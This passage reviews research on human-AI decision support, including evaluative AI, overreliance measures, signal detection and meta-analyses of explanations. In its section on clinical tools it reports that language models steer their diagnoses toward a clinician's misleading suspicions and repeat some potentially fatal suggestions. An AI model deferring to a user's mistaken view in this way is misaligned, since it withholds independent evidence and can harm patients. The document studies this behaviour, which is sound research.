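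For a black-box classifier, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues estimate the weights from the classifier's predictions rather than the true answers. A large positive weight then means that the feature is typical of houses the classifier labels expensive, and the evidence is wrong if the classifier is wrong about those houses.

### House prices with and without a recommendation

Le and colleagues ran the first controlled comparison of this kind of evidence with recommendations. They trained a naive Bayes classifier on house sales in Ames, Iowa, and asked 302 online participants whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw each house's construction quality, age, location, kitchen quality, fireplaces and air conditioning. One group also saw the AI's answer with the weights of evidence for it. Another saw the same weights, but not which price they referred to. The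 evaluative group saw no answer but could pick any of the three prices from a menu to see the weights for it.

The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong on six of the 12 and confident on three of those six. They didn't tell participants how often it was wrong.

Participants divided 100 points among the three prices to show how likely they thought each was. The researchers used these points to calculate a Brier score, which rewards people for being confident when they are right and unsure when they are wrong. A person who gives probability $c$ to their chosen answer scores $(1-c)^2$ if it is right and $c^2$ if it is wrong, and lower scores are better. For example, someone who is 80% sure scores 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong.

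| | Answer and evidence for it | Evidence for a hidden answer | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Overreliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Underreliance | 17.8% | 41.2% | 24.4% |
| Minutes for the whole task | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The evaluative group had a better Brier score than the recommendation group (p = .016) and much lower overreliance (p < .001), but higher underreliance (p = .001). It took no longer. The group shown evidence for a hidden answer did badly, although a similar display had helped people learn about nutrition. In this experiment, people had to guess which price the six bars referred to.

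The Brier score did improve, but only slightly. A person who always put 50% on their chosen answer would have scored 0.25, which is better than any group's average. So people were still overconfident, which isn't surprising when half of the AI's answers were wrong and nobody had warned them.

The paper's formula for overreliance counts any wrong answer on a house the AI got wrong, even if the participant chose a different wrong price. Somebody who ignored the tool and guessed at random would therefore be counted as overrelying on two thirds of those houses. The formula does make accuracy easy to calculate, and it works out at 61% for the evaluative group, 54% with recommendations and 52% with evidence for a hidden answer.

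### When the trade stops paying

The evaluative design exchanged errors of one kind for errors of another. Compared with recommendations, it lowered the error rate by 20.56 percentage points on houses where the AI was wrong and raised it by 6.61 points where the AI was right. With an AI that is right a share $a$ of the time, the change in accuracy would be

$$20.56\,(1-a)-6.61\,a$$

This is positive only while

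$$a<\frac{20.56}{20.56+6.61}\approx 0.76$$

When the AI is right 50% of the time, as in Le and colleagues' test, the design raises decision accuracy by 7 percentage points. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the design would lower decision accuracy by about 4 points. The benefit disappears once AI accuracy reaches 76%, at the latest. The paper's text, unlike its formula, describes overreliance as making the same decision as the AI when the AI is wrong. If that is what the researchers counted, some of the people who avoided the AI's wrong price will have picked the other wrong one. The true gain would then be smaller, and it would disappear at a lower AI accuracy.

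These rates may not hold exactly with another AI. A better classifier would also produce better evidence, and people who knew it was usually right might follow it more closely. Still, the break-even point is very close to the one for cognitive forcing in the meal experiment, which was about 79%. Evaluative AI was supposed to do something that delaying the advice could not, but this evidence suggests a similar trade-off, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

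### Evidence that points the wrong way

Le and colleagues also had 95 other people do the same task and explain each choice in writing. On 10 of the 12 houses, those who could see evidence for every price (the evaluative group) mentioned that evidence more often than the other groups did. The other groups more often relied on the house's features and their own background knowledge. People in the evaluative group also noticed when two prices had about equally strong support. One participant, deciding between low and medium, chose medium because the house's age counted heavily against low.

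This is roughly the behaviour Miller hoped for. But for one house, every weight favoured a medium price and the evidence against a high price was strong. All the participants chose medium, but the house had sold for a high price. Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence. Showing the other options did not help participants, because the evidence about those options came from the same mistaken model.

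The three prices were equally common in the training data, so the option with the largest total weight was also, at least approximately, the AI's prediction. To do better than the AI, people had to add something of their own. Le and colleagues write this as

$$\text{woe}(h)=\sum_i \gamma_i\,\text{woe}(h\mid x_i)$$

where $\gamma_i$ is how important the person thinks feature $i$ is. A dermatologist who sees that a classifier has put a lot of weight on dense hair, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis, can set its $\gamma$ to zero. In the experiment, the instructions told everyone that construction, age and location were more important than the kitchen, fireplaces and air conditioning, because they are harder to change.

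That advice may have helped, but it isn't obviously right, because the weights already reflect how strongly each feature was associated with price in past sales. A person who gives the kitchen less weight because it is easy to replace loses information unless the model has overstated its importance. A lay participant pricing a house in Iowa often won't have as good a reason to ignore a feature as the dermatologist has to ignore the hair.

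### Incomes, and no improvement

Jaroslaw Kornowicz was preparing a similar experiment when Le and colleagues reported theirs. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, he asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that a person earned more than the median income, using 20 characteristics such as age, education, number of children and whether they smoked. Miller meant evaluative AI for rare decisions with something at stake, so Kornowicz had each participant judge only four people and paid a bonus of up to £6 that depended on the Brier score of their estimates.

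The AI was a logistic regression that got 15 of the 20 available cases right. Its evidence came from SHAP, a common feature-attribution method that divides a prediction among the inputs. People in a pretest had not understood bar charts well, so a language model also described the numbers in text. The evaluative group had one button for evidence in favour of a high income and another for evidence against it. A different group saw all the evidence from the start.

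| | People | Brier score | Seconds per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI, evidence on request | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The AI alone scored 0.178, and answering 50% every time would again have scored 0.25. The evaluative group had the worst average, although Kornowicz had predicted that it would make the best decisions. However, the differences between the five groups were not significant (p = .154).

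The evaluative group did worse than the recommendation-only group by 0.057, a gap that looks too large for chance given the published averages and their spread. But it is the largest of ten possible gaps, and picking it out after seeing the results exaggerates it. Each person also made only four judgements, so the scores are noisy. The experiment is weak evidence that evaluative AI did harm, but fairly good evidence that this version of it had no large benefit.

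Of the 91 people in the evaluative group, 57 (63%) opened the evidence in every round. When participants later described how they had decided, 92% of the group without AI mentioned at least one characteristic of the people they judged, compared with 55% of the evaluative group. The average number of characteristics mentioned was about three without AI and 1.6 in the evaluative group. The same happened in the other groups with AI, and Kornowicz suspects that people left some of the thinking to the tool. Free-text answers are a crude measure, since someone who writes "I looked at the arguments for and against" may have considered many characteristics without naming them.

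### Why the two experiments disagree

Le and colleagues' house-price experiment and Kornowicz's study disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In the house-price experiment, the evaluative group saw the evidence about a low price by default and had to ask for the rest. This design falls between two of Kornowicz's groups, one that saw all the evidence from the start (0.185, where lower is better) and one that saw none until it pressed a button (0.230). His group with both a recommendation and evidence, the nearest equivalent to the recommendations Le and colleagues tested, scored 0.201, which was not significantly different from either. His recommendation-only group had the best average, but the house-price experiment had no comparable group.

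The AI's accuracy matters too. Kornowicz's AI was right 75% of the time, almost exactly the accuracy at which the gain from Le and colleagues' design would fall to zero. Le and colleagues' rates imply an improvement of 0.2 percentage points at that accuracy, too small for any experiment of this size to detect. Kornowicz's null result for incomes is therefore about what one would expect from Le and colleagues' house-price result.

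The recommendations also differed in form. For houses, the AI gave only an answer, such as "medium". For incomes, it gave a probability, which showed participants how confident it was, and copying that probability would have produced a respectable Brier score. The evidence-only and evaluative groups had to turn a list of arguments into a percentage themselves, which is difficult even with good arguments.

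Evaluative AI may add little when there are only two possible answers. Evidence against a high income is evidence for a low one, so one list of pros and cons covers both. When there are three possible prices or seven possible types of skin lesion, people can discover that an option they hadn't considered has stronger support than their favourite.

Kornowicz thought a menu that opens on one price could draw people towards that price, and his buttons are arguably closer to Miller's idea than such a menu is. But in his experiment, people scored better on average when they saw the same evidence without having to ask for it. If that difference is real, a drawback of giving people control is that some of them will use it to avoid the evidence.

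### How much evidence is enough

Two designs can lead to the same accuracy but different kinds of mistakes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates sensitivity from the threshold, both of which affect accuracy. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell the cases apart. The threshold, or criterion, is how much evidence they want before saying yes.

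Take two forensic analysts who decide whether files match a suspect. The hit rate $H$ is the share of true matches an analyst accepts, and the false alarm rate $F$ is the share of false matches she accepts. With $Z$ for the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, the two measures are

$$d'=Z(H)-Z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,[Z(H)+Z(F)]$$

| | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity $d'$ | Threshold $c$ |
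|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious analyst | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Lenient analyst | 0.90 | 0.34 | 1.69 | −0.43 |

If half of the files are true matches, the cautious analyst is right 80% of the time and the lenient one 78%. They are equally good at telling true matches from false ones, and an accuracy score would hardly distinguish them. But the lenient analyst accuses 34 of every 100 innocent people, and the cautious one accuses 20.

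Michaela Benk and Miller used these measures in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. They gave 290 people in Britain grids of 16 words, some meant to mislead, and asked whether a particular theme was present. Participants completed ten practice grids with feedback, then ten grids without it. A simulated AI was right 70% of the time. One group had no AI, and another explored evidence and uncertainty without a recommendation. Three more groups got a recommendation, one alone, one with an explanation, and one with a way to explore other interpretations.

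Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did sensitivity. The thresholds did.

| | Threshold compared with no AI | p |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 | .002 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 | < .001 |
| Recommendation and exploration | −0.21 | < .001 |
| Exploration without recommendation | −0.09 | .137 |

People who saw recommendations required less evidence before saying a theme was present. In two of the recommendation groups, this threshold also dropped between practice and test, but it did not drop without recommendations. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias and argue that evaluative designs avoid it.

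The paper reports comparisons with the group that had no AI, but no direct test between the evaluative group and the recommendation groups. The uncertainty around each figure is about 0.06, so the gap of 0.10 between exploration and a bare recommendation could easily be chance, while the gap of 0.25 between exploration and a recommendation with an explanation probably isn't. There is reasonable evidence that explained recommendations lower the threshold more than evaluative AI does, but little evidence that bare recommendations do.

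Whether a lower threshold is a bias depends on where people start. The baseline in this experiment was 1.16, which is very cautious. Someone with that threshold and a sensitivity of 1 would spot only about 25% of the themes that were present and wrongly report 5% of absent ones. Lowering the threshold by 0.34 would raise those figures to 37% and 9%. That is an improvement if themes are present half of the time and both errors matter equally, but it might not be in a criminal investigation. Benk and Miller are right that a designer should know about the shift, but calling it a bias assumes that people without AI had the right threshold.

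The evaluative group took 48.5 seconds per grid, compared with 28.9 seconds with only a recommendation, and was no more accurate. But its sensitivity improved the most between practice and test, which might matter over a longer period.

Benk and Miller also write that experts are just as susceptible to the shift as novices. All their participants were lay people, and "experts" here means those who knew more about this kind of task. More knowledge went with better sensitivity but had no detectable effect on the threshold. This result may not apply to professionals such as radiologists, whose expertise is different from skill at word puzzles.

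Sensitivity in this experiment measures how well people tell real themes from false ones, not how well they tell right advice from wrong. The same formulas can measure the latter if agreeing with right advice counts as a hit and agreeing with wrong advice counts as a false alarm. Applied to the house prices, with every error on a house the AI got wrong treated as agreement, they give a sensitivity of about 0.28 with recommendations and 0.61 with evidence for every price. The threshold rises from −0.78 to −0.39. These rough figures, based on group averages, suggest that evidence for every price made people less willing to agree with the AI, as cognitive forcing does, and also somewhat better at choosing when to agree.

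### Where is that ship going?

Evaluative AI may help more with hard cases than with easy ones. Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues (2025), in *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition*, tested this in maritime surveillance, where analysts try to infer a vessel's intentions from its movements. They showed 275 online participants six scenarios and asked which of three ports the vessel was heading for and whether to send the Coast Guard. The AI was right half the time. One group saw its answer with an explanation, a second saw the probabilities as well, and a third saw only the movements that counted most for and against each destination.

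In the two simple scenarios, people predicted the destination better with the AI's answer than with only evidence, but the evidence group did better in three of the four complex scenarios. Evidence was significantly better than the version with probabilities in only one of the six scenarios. The results for the Coast Guard were mixed, with evidence significantly better than the plain answer in one scenario and significantly worse in two.

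On the destination task, people with evidence overrelied less and underrelied more, as in the house-price task. They finished faster than people who saw the probabilities. Alshehri and colleagues think people may have used the evidence to check what they already believed, without looking at every option. That would be efficient, but it isn't the search for contrary evidence that Miller had in mind. People also found the explanation given with the plain answer more satisfying.

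The favourable results come from experiments in which the AI was wrong half of the time, and Miller co-authored both. Neither fact invalidates the results. A 50% error rate is useful for studying errors, but few hospitals would buy a tool that was wrong that often.

### Skin lesions and infants' movements

Miller's example was a dermatologist with a difficult lesion, and *Visual Evaluative AI* turns it into working software. The user uploads a magnified image and picks one of seven diagnoses. The program finds visual concepts in the image and gives the weight of each for or against that diagnosis. In one version the concepts have names, such as "regular pigmentation", which the program learned from a second set of images that doctors use with a seven-point checklist. In the other version the program finds the concepts itself and labels them only "Feature 1" or "Feature 2", with five similar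 images to illustrate each one.

Le and colleagues replaced the last stage of an ordinary image classifier with weight of evidence and found that performance didn't suffer for the best of the three classifiers. On 140 test images, the version with eight unnamed concepts scored 80.6 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, against 80.3 for the original and 79.5 for the version with named concepts. They take this as a sign that the evidence is accurate. The scores show that the concepts contain enough information to sort the lesions, but not that what the program labels "regular pigmentation" is regular pigmentation, which a dermatologist has to know before she can weigh it. They have not yet tested the tool with doctors.

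The most detailed study of clinicians comes from a Norwegian hospital. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Tor Sporsem and colleagues followed a team for 18 months as it built a system that predicts an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Specialists usually can't diagnose the condition confidently until a child is between one and two years old, and they rely heavily on intuition. The developers expected to have to explain how the model worked, but when they asked the clinicians what explanations they needed, the clinicians couldn't say.

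So the team showed them bare predictions and waited for questions. The system gave the second infant a risk of 1%, but the clinicians had seen some slightly worrying signs. One asked whether she could see what the model had seen. The team then added a graph of the predicted risk for every five seconds of video. The third infant's predicted risk was 8% overall, but it rose in the last 30 seconds. The clinicians replayed that part, noticed a clenched fist, and decided that on its own it was probably a coincidence.

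The system and the clinicians seriously disagreed about only one of the nine infants. The system put the risk at 76%, while the clinicians thought it was low. The specialist asked herself what she had missed. She watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, on which the child did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to keep a closer watch.

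The graph worked because it sent the clinicians back to the video, where they could use what they knew. It did not show why the model had rated a passage as suspicious. Sporsem and colleagues interpret this as evaluative AI, which stretches the term somewhat. The system gave a prediction, offered no evidence for any alternative, and showed its output only after the clinicians had decided on treatment, as the hospital required to protect the infants. The design is closer to having people answer first and then check the AI's advice against something verifiable. The study can't show whether the clinicians made better decisions, because it involved only three of them and doesn't report which infants turned out to have the condition.

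The experiment on time-critical decisions in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* was larger, with 35 clinicians from six hospital systems. They watched videos of 12 simulated patients and mainly had to decide whether each needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. But the experiment tested summaries of information, and no study has yet compared evaluative AI with recommendations when doctors have time to think about a diagnosis.

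### A tool that comes round to the doctor's view

Newer tools may get their evidence from language models instead of a formula with fixed weights. Yin and colleagues mention a 2024 system in which a language model produces the arguments for and against in conversation. This would suit doctors, who could raise any hypothesis in their own words. But there is a risk that the model's answer will depend on what the doctor seems to believe, whereas a fixed formula gives a finding the same weight for melanoma whoever asks.

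Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how much a clinician's list of possible diagnoses changes the list a language model gives. They gave 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to eight models in 21 configurations, which differed in how much reasoning the model did before answering. Each model listed possible diagnoses, first from the case alone and then after seeing a clinician's list and being told to do its own analysis. In one condition the list came from an expert and included the right diagnosis, and in another it was misleading and omitted it.

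With the expert's list, the models included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of that gain is copying, since the answer was on the list. With the misleading list, they included it 5.4 points less often on average. The drop varied widely between models. GPT-4o, the oldest kind of model in the comparison, fell 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro fell by almost nothing. GPT-5 fell 10.4 points without reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings.

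The misleading clinician also suggested next steps, and expert raters judged that some of them could kill the patient. On average, the models repeated 32% of these potentially fatal suggestions. When Lopez and colleagues kept only the suggestions that the models made in more than half of 20 runs, the figure fell to 5%.

This is a problem for evaluative AI because a doctor who suspects the wrong disease has the greatest need for evidence against it, and a model biased towards her suspicion will give her less of it. She would have trouble noticing, because the output looks like an independent analysis. Lopez and colleagues measured lists of diagnoses, not evidence for and against a hypothesis, so the size of the problem in an evaluative tool is unknown.

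In the three models tested, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, simply telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered the accuracy lost to misleading lists and kept the benefit of the expert's lists. A designer could also have the model write out the evidence on every plausible diagnosis before the clinician names one, and show that evidence only when she asks.

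## Pooled evidence and the dispute over explanation as the lever

Many of the experiments described so far were too small to detect a modest benefit from explanations. A meta-analysis has a better chance because it combines the results of many experiments and gives more weight to the precise ones. To put different tasks on one scale, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation of individual scores:

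$$g=\frac{\text{average of group 1}-\text{average of group 2}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, an effect of 0.5 is a difference of five points.

### Explained against unexplained AI

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found nine usable articles. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people working alone by 0.59 standard deviations, but that gain includes the effect of the advice itself. They did only 0.07 standard deviations better than people given advice without explanations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30. That estimate is based on 11 comparisons and 999 observations, too few to rule out a worthwhile benefit. Schemmer and colleagues also counted confidence scores as explanations, so their figure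 doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covered three times as many articles. People performed 0.52 standard deviations better with explained AI than with no support, and 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) better with explained AI than with unexplained AI. The second comparison involved about 7,700 participants. An effect of 0.09 is very small. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw explanations would outperform a randomly chosen person who used unexplained AI about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

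Even the overall estimate of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, checking, for example, whether researchers assigned people to groups at random and whether they dropped participants afterwards. The benefit of explanations over unexplained advice was 0.28 in studies at high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 (not significant) in those at low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (p = .06).

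No kind of explanation clearly did better than the others. The estimates were 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and the differences were not significant. The interval for examples ran from −0.14 to 0.27, so we can't tell from these data whether examples help more than feature attribution. Haag suggests that an explanation works when its form fits the task, but did not measure fit. The idea is plausible because photographs of similar meals and lists of similar borrowers give people very different things to check.

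The meta-analysis also covers only accuracy, averaged over right and wrong advice, so an average effect near zero could hide a consistent change in how readily people accept advice.

### People with AI against the better of the two

Complementary performance is measured differently, by comparing the human-AI pair with whichever partner does better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments that had measured people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to search for the papers, read them and extract the numbers.

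| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% interval for the comparison with the better of the two | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
| Effect sizes in that comparison | 370 | 171 |

The two analyses share almost no studies, yet in both, AI helps people and the human-AI pair usually performs worse than the better of the two alone. The newer figure is based on the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone. When the researchers removed eight outlying experiments, it shrank to −0.20 but stayed statistically significant. They checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each step.

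Results differ widely between the experiments behind these averages. *Confirmation bias*, a 2025 paper on overseeing AI systems, notes that the earlier analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023. In that analysis, the effect also varied with the type of task. Choosing between fixed options was associated with a loss of 0.27, while creating something, such as a text or an image, was associated with a gain of 0.19 that was not itself statistically significant.

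Who was better alone made the greatest difference in 2024. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same AI accuracy and the same screen for different tasks:

| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
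| Pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Someone who took the AI's answer in a random 78% of cases would score about 69% on the hotel reviews, so people may have had no ability to tell good advice from bad. On the birds, choosing at random between their own answers and the AI's would give people at most 81%, so they must have chosen well. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

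In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference, and the researchers suggested that the field pay less attention to both. In 2026 they found that AI systems with explanations were associated with a larger gain over people alone (p = .002), but reported no such link with complementary performance. The newer result doesn't conflict with Haag's, because it compares different experiments rather than groups within an experiment. The larger gain could also arise if explanations led people to follow a strong AI more often.

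### Would feedback make explanations useful?

Berger and colleagues think this pessimism comes partly from how researchers run their experiments. In most experiments, participants never found out whether they had been right, so they couldn't learn when the AI's reasons were worth believing. The team went back to the 2024 data and grouped the results by whether participants got outcome feedback.

| | Effect sizes | People with AI against the better of the two | 95% interval |
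|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The estimated difference is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Where people saw no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. We would expect this pattern if feedback teaches people how to read explanations, but it could also have other causes. None of the 74 studies assigned some people to get feedback and others not to, so the comparison is between experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems.

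The details of the feedback studies support this objection. Only four papers in the set had conditions with both explanations and feedback. One was the experiment with beer reviews and LSAT questions by Bansal and colleagues, who deliberately chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, which by itself makes complementary performance easier. Their participants who got feedback and a confidence score, but no explanation, did just as well. In another of the four, by Alufaisan and colleagues, explanations also brought no significant improvement. Berger and colleagues found that the direction of their result held when they added other study characteristics one at a time, but this check can't account for differences that nobody recorded.

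There is still a good argument for feedback. A loan officer who sees how earlier loans turned out can learn that the classifier does badly with irregular incomes, which she could not learn from a display of feature weights. This kind of learning addresses the problem that Guo, Wu, Hullman and colleagues found when they re-analysed the LSAT data, where people accepted advice about as often as they should have, but on the wrong questions. In three datasets that recorded decisions one by one, Berger and colleagues found that people came to side with the better-performing AI over time when they had informative signals to learn from, but not otherwise.

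A trivia tournament offers limited evidence that practice helps experts. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced players who teamed up with AI systems over 24 matches. Across rounds in which the players discussed the AI's suggestions before answering, their share of wrong answers fell from 28% to 18%. The study had no group without feedback, and the rounds had different themes, so easier questions may explain some of the improvement.

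Feedback is hard to get outside a game. A bank waits years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have. A doctor who sends a patient home may not hear what happened next. Training on old cases with known outcomes avoids the delay, but what people learn about the AI's weak spots may not hold for current patients or after the developers update the model.

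### Explanations for a stated decision

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, blame the null results on a more basic problem, which is that researchers often develop an explanation method without saying which decision it should improve. They want researchers to specify the possible actions, the unknown facts that matter, the payoff for each combination of actions and facts, and how the available information relates to those facts. Researchers can then calculate how much an explanation could help before showing it to anyone.

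They use a biopsy as an example. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, one that finds nothing scores 0, and leaving the patient alone scores 0.5. Suppose that 40% of patients have the disease (the percentages here are invented). Without looking at individual patients, the best policy is never to do a biopsy, which scores 0.5. Now suppose that X-rays divide patients into two equal groups, one with a 70% chance of disease and one with a 10% chance. Doing a biopsy only in the first group scores

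$$0.5\times 0.7 + 0.5\times 0.5 = 0.6$$

so the information in the X-ray is worth at most 0.1. In symbols, with $R_X$ for the best expected score using the case information $X$ and $R_0$ for the best score without it, the potential gain is

$$R_X - R_0$$

An explanation of the classifier's output can't raise this best score, as in the framework for measuring reliance. A perfect reasoner who could see all the inputs wouldn't gain anything from the output itself either. The case for explanations therefore depends on people being imperfect. For example, an explanation may help a doctor notice or use something in the X-ray that she would otherwise have missed.

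The next step is to find out how well doctors already do. If a perfect reasoner who knew only the doctors' usual decisions could score 0.58, the X-rays can add just 0.02, and an explanation is unlikely to show much benefit. An experiment comparing decisions with and without the explanation makes sense only after this step.

When Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied this to earlier experiments, it helped explain some of the results. The explanations for beer and book reviews contained little that people had not already worked out, so they were unlikely to help. On fake hotel reviews, people judged poorly on their own and had much more room to improve. Highlighting the words that mattered to the classifier raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points and showing similar examples raised it by 8, but highlighting random words also raised it by 7. The intervals around these figures overlap, so much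 of the gain may have had little to do with the information in the explanation.

The framework also gives a reason to doubt Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation must let people verify an answer. Warning a doctor that the model is unreliable for patients like hers proves nothing about her patient, but it could lead her to rely on something that only she has noticed.

The approach requires researchers to have cases with known outcomes. For X-rays or free text, they also have to group similar cases before they can estimate anything, so the result depends partly on the grouping. They must then assign a numerical payoff to each outcome. Where people disagree about the payoffs, Guo, Ustun and Hullman propose repeating the calculation over a range of them. This helps when it is uncertain how bad a missed disease is, but works less well when a decision-maker realises halfway through that the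 stated goal was the wrong one.

### Audit, contestation and debugging

Most of these studies asked whether a person made more correct decisions about single cases, which is only one reason to want explanations. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman lists other decisions that an explanation might serve, such as a refused applicant deciding whether to try changing something about the application, or a developer deciding how to improve a model. The test for the applicant is whether people who make the suggested change then get the loan, which experiments on loan officers' accuracy do not measure.

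The experiment with wolves and huskies was an early success of this kind, because explanations revealed that a classifier was relying on snow. In a modern version, Guo, Ustun and Hullman trained one model on data with toxic comments and another on data without them, then tested whether explanations based on a model's internal features could reveal which data it was trained on. Three features contained nearly all the information needed. A language model standing in for a human judge did 2 percentage points better with three features than with none, and 4 points better with five. The explanations therefore contained far more information than this stand-in used.

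Faithfulness matters more here than for a single decision. An applicant who hears that her income was too low, when the classifier relied on her postcode, will contest the wrong thing, and an auditor given the same explanation would miss the problem.

Readers of Hullman's post raised considerations that matter even to the person deciding but that an accuracy score leaves out. One pointed out that a radiologist who is responsible for a diagnosis may reasonably refuse to use a black box, so an explained system could help simply because doctors would be willing to use it. Another imagined a loan officer who learns that an AI rejected an applicant because being transgender made the applicant's job less secure. The officer might approve the loan after seeing that explanation, which could count as a worse decision if judged by repayment. Hullman agreed that a full account of explanations should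 cover cases where the stated decision problem is wrong.

None of this requires a bank to show loan officers an explanation for every application. The bank could give explanations to auditors and to applicants who ask, and choose what to show officers based on what helps them decide.

### Confidence scores and second answers

Another proposal is to show people how uncertain the AI is. Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often leave uncertainty out of explainable AI, since a good probability directly gives people the information they need. But a confidence score has to be informative in the cases where people need it. In the trivia tournament, when a team and the AI disagreed, using the AI's stated confidence to choose between their answers was little better than tossing a coin.

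Showing the AI's two most likely answers gives people an alternative to consider without asking them to interpret a percentage. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using questions about long texts, facts, specialist knowledge and deception. The study had over 420 online participants and used GPT-5-mini as the AI. On the main test set of 952 questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority human answer to each question was right 49.9% of the time.

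The researchers first tried combining human and AI judgements without showing people anything, by sending a question to people when the AI's confidence was low. This raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points to 69.3%, but the study was far too small to establish a gain of that size. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect routing could have raised accuracy by at most about nine points. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and on the deception questions its confidence was unrelated to whether it was right.

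They then showed people the AI's top two answers, with a short explanation of each, on the questions where the AI was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the AI, a difference of less than one question out of the 122 tested. When the AI's first answer was right, people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points (p = .006). When it was wrong, the rise was 5.3 points and not significant. The study doesn't report a direct test of the difference between these two gains, but the result fits the familiar pattern in which help mostly makes people agree with the AI.

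When shown two answers, people still treated the first as a recommendation. They tended to anchor on it and discount the second, even when the second was right. People did better with suggestions that gave them something quick to check, such as a specific claim to look for in a long text. On tedious questions, they used wrong suggestions as a shortcut. Displays that leave out the order might work better, but Xu and colleagues tested only one.

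### Dividing the work

In nearly all the experiments behind the 2024 meta-analysis, the person and the AI each did the whole task, and the person then chose between two complete answers. Vaccaro and colleagues think each should instead do the parts it does best. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the task this way in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labour had higher complementary performance (p = .031), but the team tested many study characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. Researchers may also divide work mainly where the task makes it easy.

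Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each difficult question into parts, about nine on average. People answered the parts on which the AI was unsure, and the AI combined the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on questions that needed a web search, but fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. It didn't change on questions about deception, because the sub-questions missed the issue. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be behaving suspiciously, the model produced sub-questions about gardening, so nobody was asked about the AI's behaviour. The subsets were small, with only about 15 science questions, so the exact figures mean little. But dividing a task between people and an AI clearly requires someone to understand the whole task well enough to divide it.

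A study of court work had a more natural division. In Los Angeles, only 6% of people sued over debts respond to the lawsuit. When they don't, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court staff have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) re-examined 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it altogether.

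Their assistant searches the filings, about 55 pages per case, and indicates whether each requirement is met. The program drops any supporting quotations it can't find in the filings, and the user can open the rest on the original page. The user then reads a few lines and decides. Sixty-six law students reviewed 12 cases each, half of them with the assistant.

| Requirement | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
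|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, within the time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to it | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

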